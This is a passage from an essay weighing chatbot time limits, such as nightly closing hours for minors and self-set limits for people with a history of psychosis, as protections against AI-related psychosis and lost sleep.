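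This ranking assumes that long conversations do most people no harm as long as the chatbot's replies are sound. The order would reverse if an experiment showed that unlimited time with an even-handed chatbot made ordinary users lose a lot of sleep and left many of them worse off. The 70 others would then benefit from a cap as well, and better replies would not remove the danger. A nightly closing time for everyone would move to the top of the list, because it works without a detector.

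### Minors

The argument from autonomy is much weaker for a 14-year-old, whose parents already decide when she goes to bed. For minors, a nightly closing time that is on by default seems reasonable even without good evidence that it prevents delusions. South Korea's gaming curfew suggests that a closing time wouldn't add much sleep.

Limits on conversations can still hurt users. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, analysed 3,930 Reddit posts that seemed to be by or about teenagers. Some posters described age restrictions as the loss of a way to cope, and some wanted narrower limits and time to adjust. Companies should therefore announce new limits well ahead and leave the companion intact. They also need a better way to identify minors, since young people could easily join Character.AI with a false age (*Restoration, Exploration and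 Transformation*, 2026).

Time limits don't make the replies safe either. Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT for Teens, which has Quiet Hours and break reminders, and found that it failed in five key areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*).

Protections for minors also end just as the peak years for the onset of psychosis begin. Those years are 18 to 21, according to Michigan Medicine's *AI and psychosis*, which adds that 22 percent of Americans that age use generative AI for mental health advice. A company could leave a teenager's closing hours in place after her eighteenth birthday until she chose to turn them off. This would respect her right to decide while keeping the limit as the default at the age when she may need it most.

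### People with a history of psychosis

Østergaard, who warned of the problem in 2023, urges caution about chatbots for people with serious mental illnesses such as bipolar disorder, according to Neuroscience News. For people who have already had an episode, the first measure should be limits set in advance. They know they are at risk, and many can recognise the early signs, such as several nights of poor sleep.

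Companies shouldn't impose such limits by finding out who has a diagnosis. That would invade patients' privacy and miss most of the people concerned. In *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, most of the 28 patients with AI psychosis were in their first episode, so a rule based on past illness would have reached at most 11 of them.

The hardest question is how binding the limit should be. If Ms. A can cancel it with one tap, it will fail on the night she needs it, but if she can never cancel it, she will still be bound by it months later, when she may be well. As a fair compromise, the app could tighten the limit as soon as she asked but wait two days before loosening it, which would give her a chance to sleep and perhaps to talk to her psychiatrist first.
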